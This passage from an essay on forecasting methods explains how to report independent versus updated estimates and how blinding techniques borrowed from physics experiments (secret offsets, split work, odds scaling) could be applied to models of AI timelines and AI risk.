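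Forecasters who have already seen everyone's numbers can still report their independent impression and their all-things-considered view separately, as Hinton did. Suppose two people's independent timelines each have a typical error of 10 years, and the errors are unrelated. Their average has a typical error of about 7 years. If each person reads the other's date and publishes the average, both publish the same, better number. But a reader who treats the two published dates as independent will think their average has a typical error of only 5 years. If both people also publish their independent impressions, the reader can work out that the error is still about 7 years. But nobody can check an independent impression, and some people, like Gowers, aren't sure of their own.

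### A blinded timeline model

Suppose a forecaster, Ruiz, is building a model of when AI will be able to automate AI research, and a colleague, Tan, keeps the result hidden from her. *Flexible Yet Fair* explains, for psychology experiments, that this takes two people because one has to hide the results while the other designs the analysis. Ruiz's model is a long simulation, but the date it predicts depends mainly on how much effective compute must grow and how fast it grows each year.

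Before the first run, Ruiz writes down her independent guess, the earlier forecasts she remembers and the sources she will use for each input. She also lists checks she can do without seeing the date the model gives. To choose them, she asks herself what she would examine if the date were 2150 or next month. The checks include the units, the age of the data, an independent review of the code, and a test of whether the model would have predicted the growth in effective compute from 2020 to 2025.

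Tan then draws a secret shift from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to every date the program displays. Suppose the shift is +41 years and the model starts from January 2027.

| Stage | Growth in effective compute needed | Growth per year | True median (Tan only) | Median that Ruiz sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 million-fold | 4-fold | December 2036 | December 2077 |
| After she replaces an outdated growth rate | 1 million-fold | 8-fold | August 2033 | August 2074 |
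| After she finds a mistake in the amount needed | 100 million-fold | 8-fold | November 2035 | November 2076 |

If the best-known forecast were 2033 and Ruiz could see the true dates, she might stop after the first correction. With the dates hidden, she finishes her list and finds the second mistake. She then finalizes the inputs, posts a dated copy of them and announces when she will publish the result. Tan reveals the shift, and Ruiz publishes a median of November 2035.

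A week later she realises that the model omits a shortage of electricity, and including it moves the median to 2037. She publishes the new median too, labels it post-blind and explains the change. A reader who suspects that she wanted a later date can still use the blind estimate.

The shift has to be large. Suppose Ruiz expects the true date to be about 2040, give or take 10 years, and Tan's bell curve has a width of 15 years. If the program displays 2060, her best guess should move to about 2046, so she has learned a good deal. With a width of 60 years, the same display should move her guess by only about six months. The program also must not draw its usual graph, because the probability of AI arriving begins at the present day, and a curve that begins in 2068 would reveal the shift exactly. BABAR had the same problem with its graphs, so its physicists had to disguise the data in them as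 well as the number.

KTeV's hidden sign would be useless here because Ruiz knows that faster growth must bring the date forward, so she could work out the sign with a single test. She will therefore always know which way a correction moves the date, but not whether the new date is closer to anyone else's.

A simple model can't be blinded this way, because Ruiz could work out the date on paper. Physicists who measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, found a better method for such cases. Their answer depended on two frequencies, so a different group measured each one and kept its own hidden offset in its results until both groups had finished. In the same way, one forecaster could estimate how much computation AI needs and another could estimate how fast computation will grow. Neither would know the date until they combined their work. Six people could each estimate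 one of Carlsmith's six probabilities, provided they agreed exactly what to assume about the earlier steps when estimating each one.

For a risk model, Tan would have to multiply the odds by a secret factor, because adding a number to a probability could push it below 0% or above 100%. If the true risk is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. A secret factor of 8 changes them to 8 to 19, so Ruiz sees a risk of about 30%.

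### What leaks out, and what hiding costs

Ruiz can't forget the forecasts she has already read. Physicists also know the accepted value of what they are measuring, but blinding works for them because it hides how their own result compares with that value. Blinding is therefore more useful for a calculated timeline than for a p(doom) that someone simply states, because without a calculation, only other people's estimates can be hidden. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method can work when a person has to judge each event by eye, and most AI risk estimates are judgements of that sort.

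Famous numbers could still affect the inputs. If Ruiz believes that AI will arrive in about 2033, she may find arguments for fast growth more convincing, even if she never looks at the output. Splitting the work between people reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a person who estimates only the growth rate still knows that a high rate means an early date.

Even after a moderator removes the numbers from a forecast, readers can often infer them from the arguments. Someone who writes that AI companies will automate their research before the next presidential election has given a timeline. The field is also so small that many readers would recognise the author from the reasoning. To remove every clue, the moderator might have to remove the evidence as well.

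The main drawback of hiding other people's views is that it also hides their evidence. If Ahmed has seen an experiment that Berg hasn't, she can learn about it in a second, open round. In that round, people should see each other's reasons as well as the median, because Berg can't learn from a median why others disagree with her. They should then publish their answers from both rounds, with a sentence on what changed their mind. If Berg moves from 2% to 5% and cites Ahmed's experiment, a reader can check whether the experiment justifies the move. If she can cite only his 10%, the reader knows not to count her 5% as an independent estimate.
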